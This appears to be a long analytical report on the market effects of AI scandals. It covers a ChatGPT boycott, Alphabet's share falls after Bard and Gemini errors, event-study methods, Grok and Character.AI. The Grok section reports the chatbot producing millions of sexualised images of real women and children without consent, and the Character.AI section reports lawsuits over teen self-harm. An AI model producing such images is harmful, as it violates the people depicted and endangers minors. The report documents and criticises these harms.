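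Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, took more market share from ChatGPT than Claude did. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites worldwide fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Claude's growth accounts for roughly 7 of those 23 percentage points. Gemini's gains probably came from Google's ability to promote it on Android phones, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*.

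Many people who tried Claude kept using ChatGPT. In *Gen AI Chatbots*, Apptopia's June brief, Blacker (2026) concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, whereas a true boycott would have lowered it.

Apptopia found one sign of damage a month later. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after the download than in the 30 days before. In the three other pairings of chatbots it studied, people spent more time in their old app after downloading a new one. Claude seems to have replaced some of people's ChatGPT use, whether or not they downloaded it in protest.

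ChatGPT's use can also grow while its share falls. In its first large funding announcement after the boycott, OpenAI still reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, figures too rounded to reveal a loss of a few million. On 29 September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had a record 61.35 billion web and app sessions that month, about 81% of the total for six chatbots.

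ChatGPT added about 33 million weekly users a month between August 2025 and February 2026, but only about 20 million a month from then until late July, when it had close to a billion. The boycott may have contributed to this slowdown, but growth was already behind OpenAI's target. The Information reported in July that ChatGPT was nearing a billion users seven months later than planned, which puts the target date at the end of 2025, two months before anyone objected to the Pentagon deal. CTV News mentioned increased competition in its report on the eventual announcement of a billion active users.

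OpenAI's revenue also recovered for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. The Financial Times, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported in August that annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion. It said a slow start to the year had ended with the launch of a new model in July. If distrust had caused the slow start, a better model might not have ended it.

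### An easy substitute

The first reason to think the boycott imposed a real penalty on OpenAI is that leaving ChatGPT was easy. Users could install Claude free in a minute, whereas a Windows user who resented Copilot would have had to buy a new computer. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing a user's saved memories from another chatbot. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* argued that switching had become "culturally normal and operationally plausible". Bhargava likewise called the boycott the easiest in history.

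Claude attracted protesters because Anthropic had just refused the terms they objected to, even though refusing hurt the company, and the same news reports described both its choice and OpenAI's. Convenience alone would not have been enough, since Gemini was just as easy to install. Downloading Claude was both a boycott of OpenAI and a "buycott" that rewarded Anthropic. Few scandals come with such a convenient alternative. If both developers had signed the same contract on the same day, angry users would have had a much weaker reason to switch.

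Users who leave an AI app can also return easily. Apptopia estimates that each month about a quarter of Americans who have stopped using AI apps start again, and half of casual users drop out. A person who deletes ChatGPT may therefore reinstall it before the next subscription payment is due, and such a short loss reduces a company's value very little.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's when the boycott began. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, ChatGPT's totals would barely have changed, while Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. The evidence fits that pattern well. Claude made a lasting gain, and ChatGPT's loss is hard to separate from a decline that had started earlier. On present data, the direct damage to OpenAI looks small. The boycott may have done more harm by introducing millions of people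 to a competitor. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that only 6% of American adults had ever used Claude as of the week before the dispute came to a head.

### The retention data that would decide it

OpenAI could settle most of this from its payment records. It could count how many of the people in the United States who were paying for ChatGPT on 26 February were still paying after one, three, six and twelve months. The same counts for a matching group from six months earlier would show how many subscribers normally leave. Comparing the US group with subscribers in countries where the dispute got little attention would help separate its effect from that of new rival products. If the boycott had a lasting effect, the share of US subscribers still paying would fall below that of the comparison groups in March and stay lower.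 If it caused only a brief spike in cancellations, the gap would close as people resubscribed.

Anthropic could run the same test in reverse by comparing people who joined Claude in the first week of March with those who joined after the Super Bowl adverts. If the March group left sooner, their switch to Claude was mostly a gesture of protest.

The nearest public substitute is data from YipitData, a research firm that analyses emailed receipts from a panel of Americans. Its *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude. Of those who had paid for both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5% only ChatGPT.

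The group with that five-to-one preference was small, at 5.6% of the panel. Its extra losses therefore come to fewer than one in 200 of all the panel's ChatGPT subscribers, even if the Pentagon deal caused every one of them. These people had also chosen Claude before the dispute. The most likely boycotters are among the other 40,857 subscribers. About a fifth of those subscribers left within six months, but nobody can tell whether that was unusual without the figure for the previous six months. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations, which would make retention look better than it was.

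### Consumers gained, government business lost

The stand that made Anthropic popular also lost it its Pentagon contract, and the company faced removal from every federal agency. The supply-chain designation threatened its partnerships with other military contractors, which was relevant to investors because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company said it would challenge the designation in court. Some experts gave it little credit for its stand. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic had helped cause the problem by exaggerating what its technology could do.

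Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the Friday and a further 25% on the Saturday, according to Lee, as new consumers signed up. But MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported in June that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. Its annualised revenue had by then grown to $47 billion, from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A $200 million contract and a weekend of new subscriptions are both small by comparison. Some companies may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal, and others may have avoided it for fear of offending the government, but the revenue figures do not show either effect.

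OpenAI depended more on consumers than Anthropic did. Businesses provided just over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in the spring of 2026, though it expected them to provide half by the end of the year. Losing the same proportion of paying consumers to a boycott would therefore have cost OpenAI a much larger share of its revenue than it would have cost Anthropic.

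## Google's Bard and Gemini errors, and what share prices show about AI failures

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when people deleted ChatGPT over the company's Pentagon agreement, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted to the boycott. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and its shares fell sharply after its AI products made public mistakes in February 2023 and February 2024. News outlets put the first loss in market value at about $100 billion and the second at between $70 billion and $90 billion. Both are far more than OpenAI could have lost in subscriptions. But share prices fall when investors expect less of a company for any reason, and in both cases investors had reasons besides public disapproval.

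### The telescope in Bard's advert

Google introduced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on Monday 6 February 2023. In a short animation on Twitter, someone asked Bard what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could share with a nine-year-old. Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken those in 2004. The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023) reports that Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday, just before a Google presentation.

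Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and closed at $99.37, according to ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error*. That was nearly 8% below Tuesday's close. Fortune's *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), published 18 minutes before trading ended, attributed the fall to the advert.

Alphabet's shares had risen by nearly 5% on Tuesday, after the Bard announcement, so the $100 billion loss on Wednesday is measured from an unusually high point. Between Monday's close and Wednesday's, the shares fell only about 3%, or roughly $40 billion, which means more than half of the loss was value that investors had added the day before.

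The rest is hard to attribute to the error because the presentation also disappointed investors. Google did not say how or when it would build Bard into its search engine, while on Tuesday Microsoft had shown a version of Bing that used ChatGPT's technology and was already open to the public. An event study of Wednesday's share price would measure the reaction to the wrong answer and the dull presentation together. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) suggests looking at price movements within the day in difficult cases. That might help a little here, though the two pieces of news came very close together.

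### Gemini's pictures of historical people

By February 2024 Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and added image generation. Users noticed that it sometimes drew white historical figures as Black, Native American or Asian people, and that it appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people, even of America's Founding Fathers. Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and paused the feature on 22 February.

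The largest fall came on the following Monday. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* reports a drop of up to 4.4% to $137.57, and a loss of more than $70 billion. *Alphabet, Google's parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall* (Dan-Awoh, 2024) gives a drop of 4.5% to $138.75. The prices probably differ because Alphabet has two classes of traded shares. The company was worth just under $1.8 trillion, so a 4.5% fall is about $80 billion.

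### The abnormal return after the pause

DPTribune's *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* compares Alphabet with the market over several days, starting from the pause. Alphabet's shares fell by 5.4%, the S&P 500 by 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with more technology companies, by 0.6%. Putting the S&P figure into the event-study formula, with alpha at zero and beta at one, gives:

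abnormal return = −5.4% − (0 + 1 × −0.3%) = −5.1%

Alphabet was worth $1.798 trillion before the pause. It lost $96.9 billion in total, of which about $92 billion was abnormal. With the Nasdaq as the benchmark, the abnormal return is −4.8%, or a loss of about $86 billion. Using a beta of 1.2 instead of one changes the first result by less than 0.1 percentage points. The rough version of the formula introduces little error here because the market barely moved, unlike in the Bud Light case.

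A less obvious flaw is that the S&P 500 includes Alphabet. If the company made up about 4% of the index, its fall lowered the index by about 0.2 points, which is most of the 0.3% attributed to the market. Without Alphabet in the benchmark, the abnormal return would be about −5.3%.

Gains in rivals' shares can distort the benchmark in the other direction. Johannesson and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that analyses such cases, give the example of the chipmaker Intel. When it announced serious delays in July 2020, shares in its competitor AMD rose, so an industry index that included AMD would have made Intel's fall look worse than it was. AI news can also affect share prices in other industries. When Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

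Whether chance could explain Alphabet's fall depends on the number of days measured. MacKinlay's earnings study implied that a single company's abnormal return varies by about 1.5 percentage points on the day of such news. Chance variation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over four days it would be about 3 points, and a fall would have to exceed about 6% to pass the usual significance test. Alphabet's four-day loss of 5.1% does not pass. Monday's 4.5% fall passes the one-day test, unless the whole market dropped by more than about 1.5% that day. Dan-Awoh also reports that it was Alphabet's second-largest daily loss in a year, which would put it well within the worst 5% of days. But choosing Monday because it was the worst day makes it more likely that a chance fall would pass the test. The fall was probably more than ordinary noise, but its cause is harder to establish.

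### Reputation or rivals

In February 2023, only a small group of testers had access to Bard, so almost nobody could have stopped using it in protest. Investors must have been reacting to what the error implied about the future. The analysts quoted by The EastAfrican talked mostly about Microsoft. Gil Luria of the investment firm DA Davidson said Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on bringing AI into search and had then rushed its announcement. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management said people were beginning to ask whether Microsoft could compete with Google's core business, though he thought the worry might be overblown.

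If investors had expected Microsoft to take a large part of that business, Microsoft's shares should have risen. They were flat halfway through Wednesday's trading, according to Fox Business' *Google shares plummet after chatbot 'Bard' gives bad answer*. This is evidence against the idea that value simply moved from Google to Microsoft. Investors may still have feared competition, since Microsoft had presented its product a day earlier and its share price may already have reflected that. Google could also lose if competition made search more expensive to run for both companies.

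Reputation mattered more in the Gemini episode. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* quotes a note by Melius Research analyst Ben Reitzes, who warned that such problems could make people see Google as "an unreliable source for AI" and create an opening for competitors. Reitzes expected AI to change how people search. In his argument, a bad reputation costs Google money because users are about to choose a new way of searching and have alternatives. The boycott of ChatGPT worked similarly, since people angry with OpenAI could install Claude.

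The timing also suggests that investors cared more about search than about offended users. The anger was public by Thursday, when Google paused the feature, but more than four-fifths of the loss over the whole period came on Monday. Investors worried about the anger itself had no reason to wait until after the weekend to sell. A warning that the mistake threatened search better explains Monday's fall, though investors may also have needed a few days to see how far the criticism would spread.

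### What happened to Google afterwards

Alphabet's shares recovered from both losses. At $137.57 after the Gemini fall, they were still 38% above their closing price on the day of the Bard error. By the end of April 2024, after strong quarterly results, the company was worth more than $2 trillion, well above its value before it paused Gemini's pictures. Investors who sold because of either error and stayed out made a poor decision. The errors may still have cost shareholders money, because the shares might have risen further without them.

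The Gemini app kept gaining users too. PPC Land reported in October 2026 that it had passed 1 billion monthly users by Alphabet's own count, up from 650 million a year earlier. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once, so it can't be compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Google can also promote Gemini on Android phones, which brings in people who never compared its reputation with a rival's. Still, a lasting belief that Google's AI was unreliable should have made such growth difficult.

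Google promised better testing after both mistakes. In 2023 a spokesperson said the telescope error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and pointed to the Trusted Tester programme, which would combine outsiders' feedback with the company's own tests. But Google had already planned to let a limited group try Bard before releasing it widely, so the error did not prompt that step. Google promised more in 2024, when Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the company would improve its launch process and test products more thoroughly. Gemini began making pictures of people again about six months later, at first only for paying and business users.

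Embarrassing mistakes continued despite more careful releases. A few months after Gemini's pictures made news, so did errors in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of chatbot failures, includes AI Overviews among the products whose mistakes severely damaged a company's reputation.

### Studies of many failures

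Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from a public database and other sources. They judged damage to reputation to be the main harm to the company in almost 90% of the incidents they analysed, and financial loss in only two. Alphabet's loss of $100 billion was the larger of the two. About 69% of the incidents led to no change in the product, 19% to a repair and 12% to a shutdown.

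"Reputational damage" in this study often means little more than bad publicity. An incident could receive the highest severity rating for negative coverage in major international media, even if no customer left. The study also relies on failures that became public, which exaggerates the share that harmed a reputation. The researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits when businesses worry about chatbot failures. With those limits, the findings fit the Google episodes well, in that many AI failures make headlines but very few cause a financial loss that an outsider can identify.

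Researchers can use event studies to look for losses too small to make headlines. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Shares fell more at smaller companies than at larger ones, and recent failures did more harm than older ones. Accuracy failures were the most costly, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

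Unfair treatment often causes more public anger than a wrong answer does, so if investors mainly feared anger, fairness failures should have ranked near the top. Accuracy failures suggest that a product doesn't work, which worries investors even if the public never hears of it. The categories can overlap, though. Google described Gemini's pictures as inaccurate, while many critics called them biased, so one researcher might count the episode as an accuracy failure and another as a fairness failure.

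The result for small companies makes sense because a faulty chatbot may be most of a small company's business but only a tiny part of Alphabet's. Investors may have reacted more harshly to recent failures because they have become less forgiving, or because companies now depend more on AI and have more to lose when it fails.

### A 21% loss at five financial firms

The largest published estimate comes from banking. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied five American firms and found that AI incidents were followed by an average abnormal loss of 21.04% over a short period. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without them.

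A loss of 21% would be extraordinary, nearly three times Alphabet's fall on the day of the Bard error. In a sample of only five firms, one can account for most of the average. For example, if four firms had each lost 5% and the fifth 85.2%, the average loss would be 21.04%, even though the typical firm lost 5%. Adding firms would soon reveal such an outlier, because in a sample of 100 the same loss would move the average by less than one percentage point.

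With only five firms, the effects of unrelated news on share prices are also unlikely to average out, and the bankruptcy and cash-flow results make such news more likely. A firm already in trouble may spend less on testing its AI, and its shares may be falling anyway. In that case, weak finances would help cause the incident, whereas the study treats them as part of the incident's impact. The research justifies examining more financial firms, but it is a poor basis for estimating what an AI failure would cost a bank.

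### Risks that investors already expected

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tianqi Jiang and three colleagues found in 2026 that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the relevant risk. Investors who read the warning may have already lowered their estimate of the company's value. Company size may also explain the result, since large companies may write more thorough warnings, and Song and colleagues found that large companies' shares react less to failures in any case. Researchers would therefore have to compare companies of similar size before crediting the warning.

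Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' securities filings. In half of them, the company had not disclosed that kind of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. They propose linking the incidents to share returns, which would show whether investors were surprised by these undisclosed risks or did not expect the incidents to cost the company money.

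Investors may also lower a company's share price before any failure happens. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) treated the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the moment when the dangers of generative AI became obvious to the stock market. They sorted American non-technology companies by their existing ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about +1.0% for the best-rated fifth. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI and depended mainly on the social part of the rating, especially privacy and data security.

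They explain the gap with a model in which a company earns more by adopting AI but runs a higher risk of a sudden disaster, such as a data breach. In simplified form:

value = (expected cash flow − chance of disaster × its cost) / (discount rate + risk premium)

The risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding a share that might suddenly collapse. The hypothetical company in the earlier boycott example would lose about 4% of its value if investors demanded an extra 0.2 percentage points. Ceccarelli and Wang think the premium changed but expected cash flow did not. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts, while options that pay out after a large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for the badly rated companies.

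If so, an event study of a failure would miss part of the cost, because some of the fall in the share price came earlier, when investors started to worry. One weakness of the evidence is that every company in the main test shares one event date, so anything else that hurt badly rated companies in early December 2022 would look like an effect of fear of AI. The researchers controlled for industry and other company characteristics, and found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

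Investors who bought after the fear set in could still profit. Among AI-exposed companies, a portfolio that bet on the badly rated ones and against the well rated ones gained around 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as the reward for accepting the risk of a disaster, but it could also mean that investors had overreacted. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which is based on 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles, found that the answer depends on the kind of AI risk, so it would be too broad to claim that investors demand higher returns for AI risk in general.

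### How a significant result can disappear

Researchers have studied cyberattacks for much longer than AI failures, and most event studies found that an attack lowers a company's share price. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, tested this again with 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. They found average abnormal losses of 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, close to earlier estimates, and then corrected the standard errors.

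The usual test divides the average by its standard error, and the result is significant if this ratio is above about 2 or below about -2. The usual calculation underestimates the standard error in two situations, both common when technology companies have bad news.

First, the companies' shares may move together. A hundred companies that rise and fall as a group contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. The correction is:

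corrected error = usual error × √(1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Here n is the number of companies. Celeny and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012 after removing general market movements, but in a sample of 100 companies the corrected error would still be √(1 + 99 × 0.012), or about 1.48, times the usual one.

Second, share prices move more when there is news, so an ordinary move on a busy day looks exceptional if a researcher judges it against quiet months. The second correction uses the variation among the companies on the event days instead.

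The table shows the test results for the 126 incidents to which the researchers could apply every correction.

| How they estimated the returns | Average loss | Usual test | Corrected for shared movements | Corrected for both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company by company | 0.84% | −2.58 | −2.10 | −1.23 |
| All companies together | 0.78% | −2.43 | −1.81 | −1.03 |

Both results are statistically significant under the usual test but not after the two corrections. The re-analysis shows that a real loss of this size is hard to tell from chance with about a hundred incidents. It does not prove that cyberattacks are harmless, because the corrections leave the average loss unchanged. A later version of the study, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues' *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, reaches the same conclusion. It also cites evidence that trading and uncertainty increase at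 a victim's rivals after an attack, which is one reason the companies' returns are not independent.

Data breaches were the only kind of attack that still seemed to lower share prices, by about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion on average. The median loss was only $105 million, since a few huge companies pull up the average. But the researchers tested ten kinds of incident. If none had any effect, and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. The finding is plausible, since a breach can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, but it needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

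AI failures are likely to raise both problems, because they often involve technology companies whose shares respond to the same news. Song and colleagues' study covers 120 failures, about as many as the 126 cyberattacks. If share prices are equally noisy around AI failures, the failures would have to lower them by about 1.3% on average to pass the strictest test. For a company worth $1.8 trillion, that is more than $20 billion. AI failures could therefore cause shareholders substantial losses without producing an average effect that the test can reliably detect.

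### Share prices when a new model comes out

Share price reactions to good news about AI give a sense of scale. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how strongly each company's share price moves with the growth of AI use. The usage data cover January 2024 to April 2026 and come from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models. In the five days around major releases by the leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9%, and the evidence for it was weaker. Releases by other developers had less effect.

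The adjusted gap is about as large as the average loss after a cyberattack, but a release moves the shares of a whole group of companies, while an attack mainly affects one. When the researchers left out the weeks with major releases, the most exposed shares still did better by about 0.34% a week, which over a month adds up to more than the average cyberattack loss. In such a market, an investor who believed in a company's AI could see an embarrassing chatbot error as a chance to buy the shares more cheaply, and doing so would have been profitable after both of Alphabet's falls.

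## Grok and Character.AI: two responses to scandals over harm

Google's errors with Bard and Gemini mostly embarrassed the company, but two other AI developers were accused of serious harm, some of it to children. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photos of real people into sexual images. Parents blamed Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, for self-harm and suicide among teenagers. Character.AI closed its main product to minors. xAI restricted Grok in stages but left much of it open. Its parent company, SpaceX, still completed the largest share sale in history.

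### The images on X

Grok has a public account on X (formerly Twitter), which xAI also owned. Users could ask it to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025 people began asking it to undress women and children. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

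They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million, but its count included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. In a random sample of 20,000 images, the group found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, but an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

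The outcry did not keep people away. X's head of product said on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Grok's own app rose from 44th place in Apple's App Store on the day after Christmas to 4th, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*. Some of the new users must have heard about Grok through the criticism.

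### What xAI restricted, and when

On 8 January X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, told Fortune (2026) that the change placed "an undue burden on the victims". The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped producing images of people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

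Meanwhile, Apple was secretly pressuring xAI. It told US senators in a letter that X had "substantially resolved its violations" of App Store rules but the Grok app had not (quoted in MacTech, 2026). Apple rejected an update and threatened to remove the app. It accepted a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

These changes did not end the problem. In February, Reuters found Grok making sexualised images even when users told it that the people in them did not consent. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters wrote in April that xAI's curbs had slowed but not stopped the flow of abusive images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described sexualised images in June. Stanciuc (2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in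 July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok.

Governments moved at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to review the chatbot and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Ofcom, which regulates online platforms in Britain, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block the site. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints and was still gathering evidence, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

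The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December either. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports left out Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people began to apply in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they already have.

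### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, acquired xAI in February 2026, taking on the scandal a few months before offering its own shares to the public. An American company going public must disclose the risks to its business in a prospectus. In its list of risks, SpaceX mentioned Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the warning that such features could lead to lawsuits, "reputational damage, user or advertiser backlash", or limits on selling the products in some countries.

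The filing put no figure on the reputational damage but was more concrete about legal trouble. In the draft that Satter and colleagues reviewed, SpaceX warned that investigations could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". SpaceX had also set aside $530 million by December for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

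A risk factor is weak evidence that a company expects the harm it describes, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned. SpaceX's warning was also narrow. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* notes that the warning covered Grok's behaviour but apparently not opposition to AI in general, which people familiar with Anthropic's plans expected Anthropic's prospectus to address.

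Investors bought the shares anyway. SpaceX had sought a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. On 11 June it raised a record $75 billion by selling shares at $135 each, which valued it at $1.77 trillion (Reuters, 2026). The shares closed 19% higher the next day, at $161.11, according to *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut* (Gioino, 2026).

### Why no penalty is visible

Neither xAI nor SpaceX had publicly traded shares in January, so there was no share price to reflect the scandal as it happened. By June, every professional investor could have read about Grok's images, so the $135 price already included any discount they applied because of them. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the scandal, so the successful sale shows that the scandal did not put buyers off but can't rule out that it lowered the price.

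The likely costs are also tiny relative to SpaceX's size. The $530 million reserve is 0.03% of the company's $1.77 trillion value. xAI, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, so even if Ofcom counted all of it, the fine could not exceed about $320 million. Advertisers could do more damage. Suppose they permanently withdrew a tenth of the $1.8 billion they spent on X in 2025, and investors valued each dollar of lost annual sales at a generous $20. SpaceX would then lose $3.6 billion in value, or 0.2%, compared with the roughly $340 billion its shares gained on their first day of trading.

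Digital Applied (2026) reports that X's advertising revenue fell by about $100 million in 2025 and kept falling in early 2026, though the filing attributed part of the later decline to a rebuild of X's advertising system. The decline began before people were using Grok on a large scale to digitally undress strangers. The scandal may have made it worse, but the published totals don't show by how much.

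#### Rockets, satellites and rented computers

At the time of the share sale, most of SpaceX's revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX had launched more than four-fifths of all the mass that reached orbit over the previous three years, so satellite operators repelled by Grok had few other launch options, whereas Tesla's customers could buy another firm's electric car. If Musk's reputation hurt SpaceX in a similar way, the damage would most likely show up in Starlink's household subscriptions. Starlink added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had expected, but nothing ties the shortfall to Musk or Grok.

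*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI business has since overtaken Starlink, with revenue of $7.56 billion in that quarter. Much of this revenue comes from renting computers to other AI developers, so it does not depend on whether people like Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for one of SpaceX's data centres, which at that rate would account for about half of the quarter's AI revenue. A user who leaves Grok for Claude in disgust may therefore still be contributing to SpaceX's revenue.

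#### Were Grok's users loyal?

X's total users rose from 520 million in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026, according to prospectus figures reported by Social Media Today. Apptopia estimates that daily use of X in the United States reached a two-year high in the first quarter, but the share of users leaving also rose. People who came to look at the images or to argue about them may not be loyal users. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article cited by Vergnolle.

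Downloads of Grok's app later fell, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today links the fall to the limits on the image tool. If that is right, the limits deterred more new users than the scandal did, which gave xAI a commercial reason to keep the limits as loose as regulators and Apple would accept. But the scandal had inflated January's total, so the fall shows that the scandal hurt the app only if April's downloads were lower than they would have been without it.

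Few people pay for Grok. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* cites a survey in which about 0.17% of American consumers and workers paid for it in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than 6% for ChatGPT. US government agencies also barely used it, although xAI had offered it to them for 42 cents each. Distrust may have contributed, since the campaign group Public Citizen had petitioned the government to suspend Grok over biased and inaccurate answers. But a weak product could also explain the low use, and Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right" the first time.

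#### What founder control explains

Musk was to hold 82% of SpaceX's votes after the sale, so other shareholders can't make him change Grok or remove him. That helps explain why xAI could resist pressure for so long, but not why investors paid so much, since they could have offered less or bought something else. The scandal's small costs and the strength of SpaceX's other businesses better explain why it didn't lower the price. Musk's control would matter more if those costs grew, because he could ignore them even if other shareholders objected.

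### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Unlike Grok's owner, Character.AI had no rocket business to offset the damage from a scandal. On 29 October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat, in which users can talk with a character about anything for as long as they like. The ban was to be complete by 25 November, and until then minors could chat for at most two hours a day. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that the decision followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. In the best-known case, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

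The day before the announcement, two US senators had said they would introduce a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Character.AI acted before any such law required it to. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he hoped "us leading the way sets a standard in the industry" and mentioned his own six-year-old, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He may well have been sincere, but the company already faced the lawsuits, and a voluntary ban would also look better to a judge or legislator than one it had resisted.

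Public pressure on Character.AI came from parents, lawyers and politicians, while the teenagers who lost access to chat wanted to keep the product as it was. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes their disappointment. In place of chat, Character.AI offered them videos, stories and streams featuring its characters, and it introduced tools to check users' ages. It also arranged access to helplines and emotional support for them, according to Sacra.

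In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others. They did not publish the terms.

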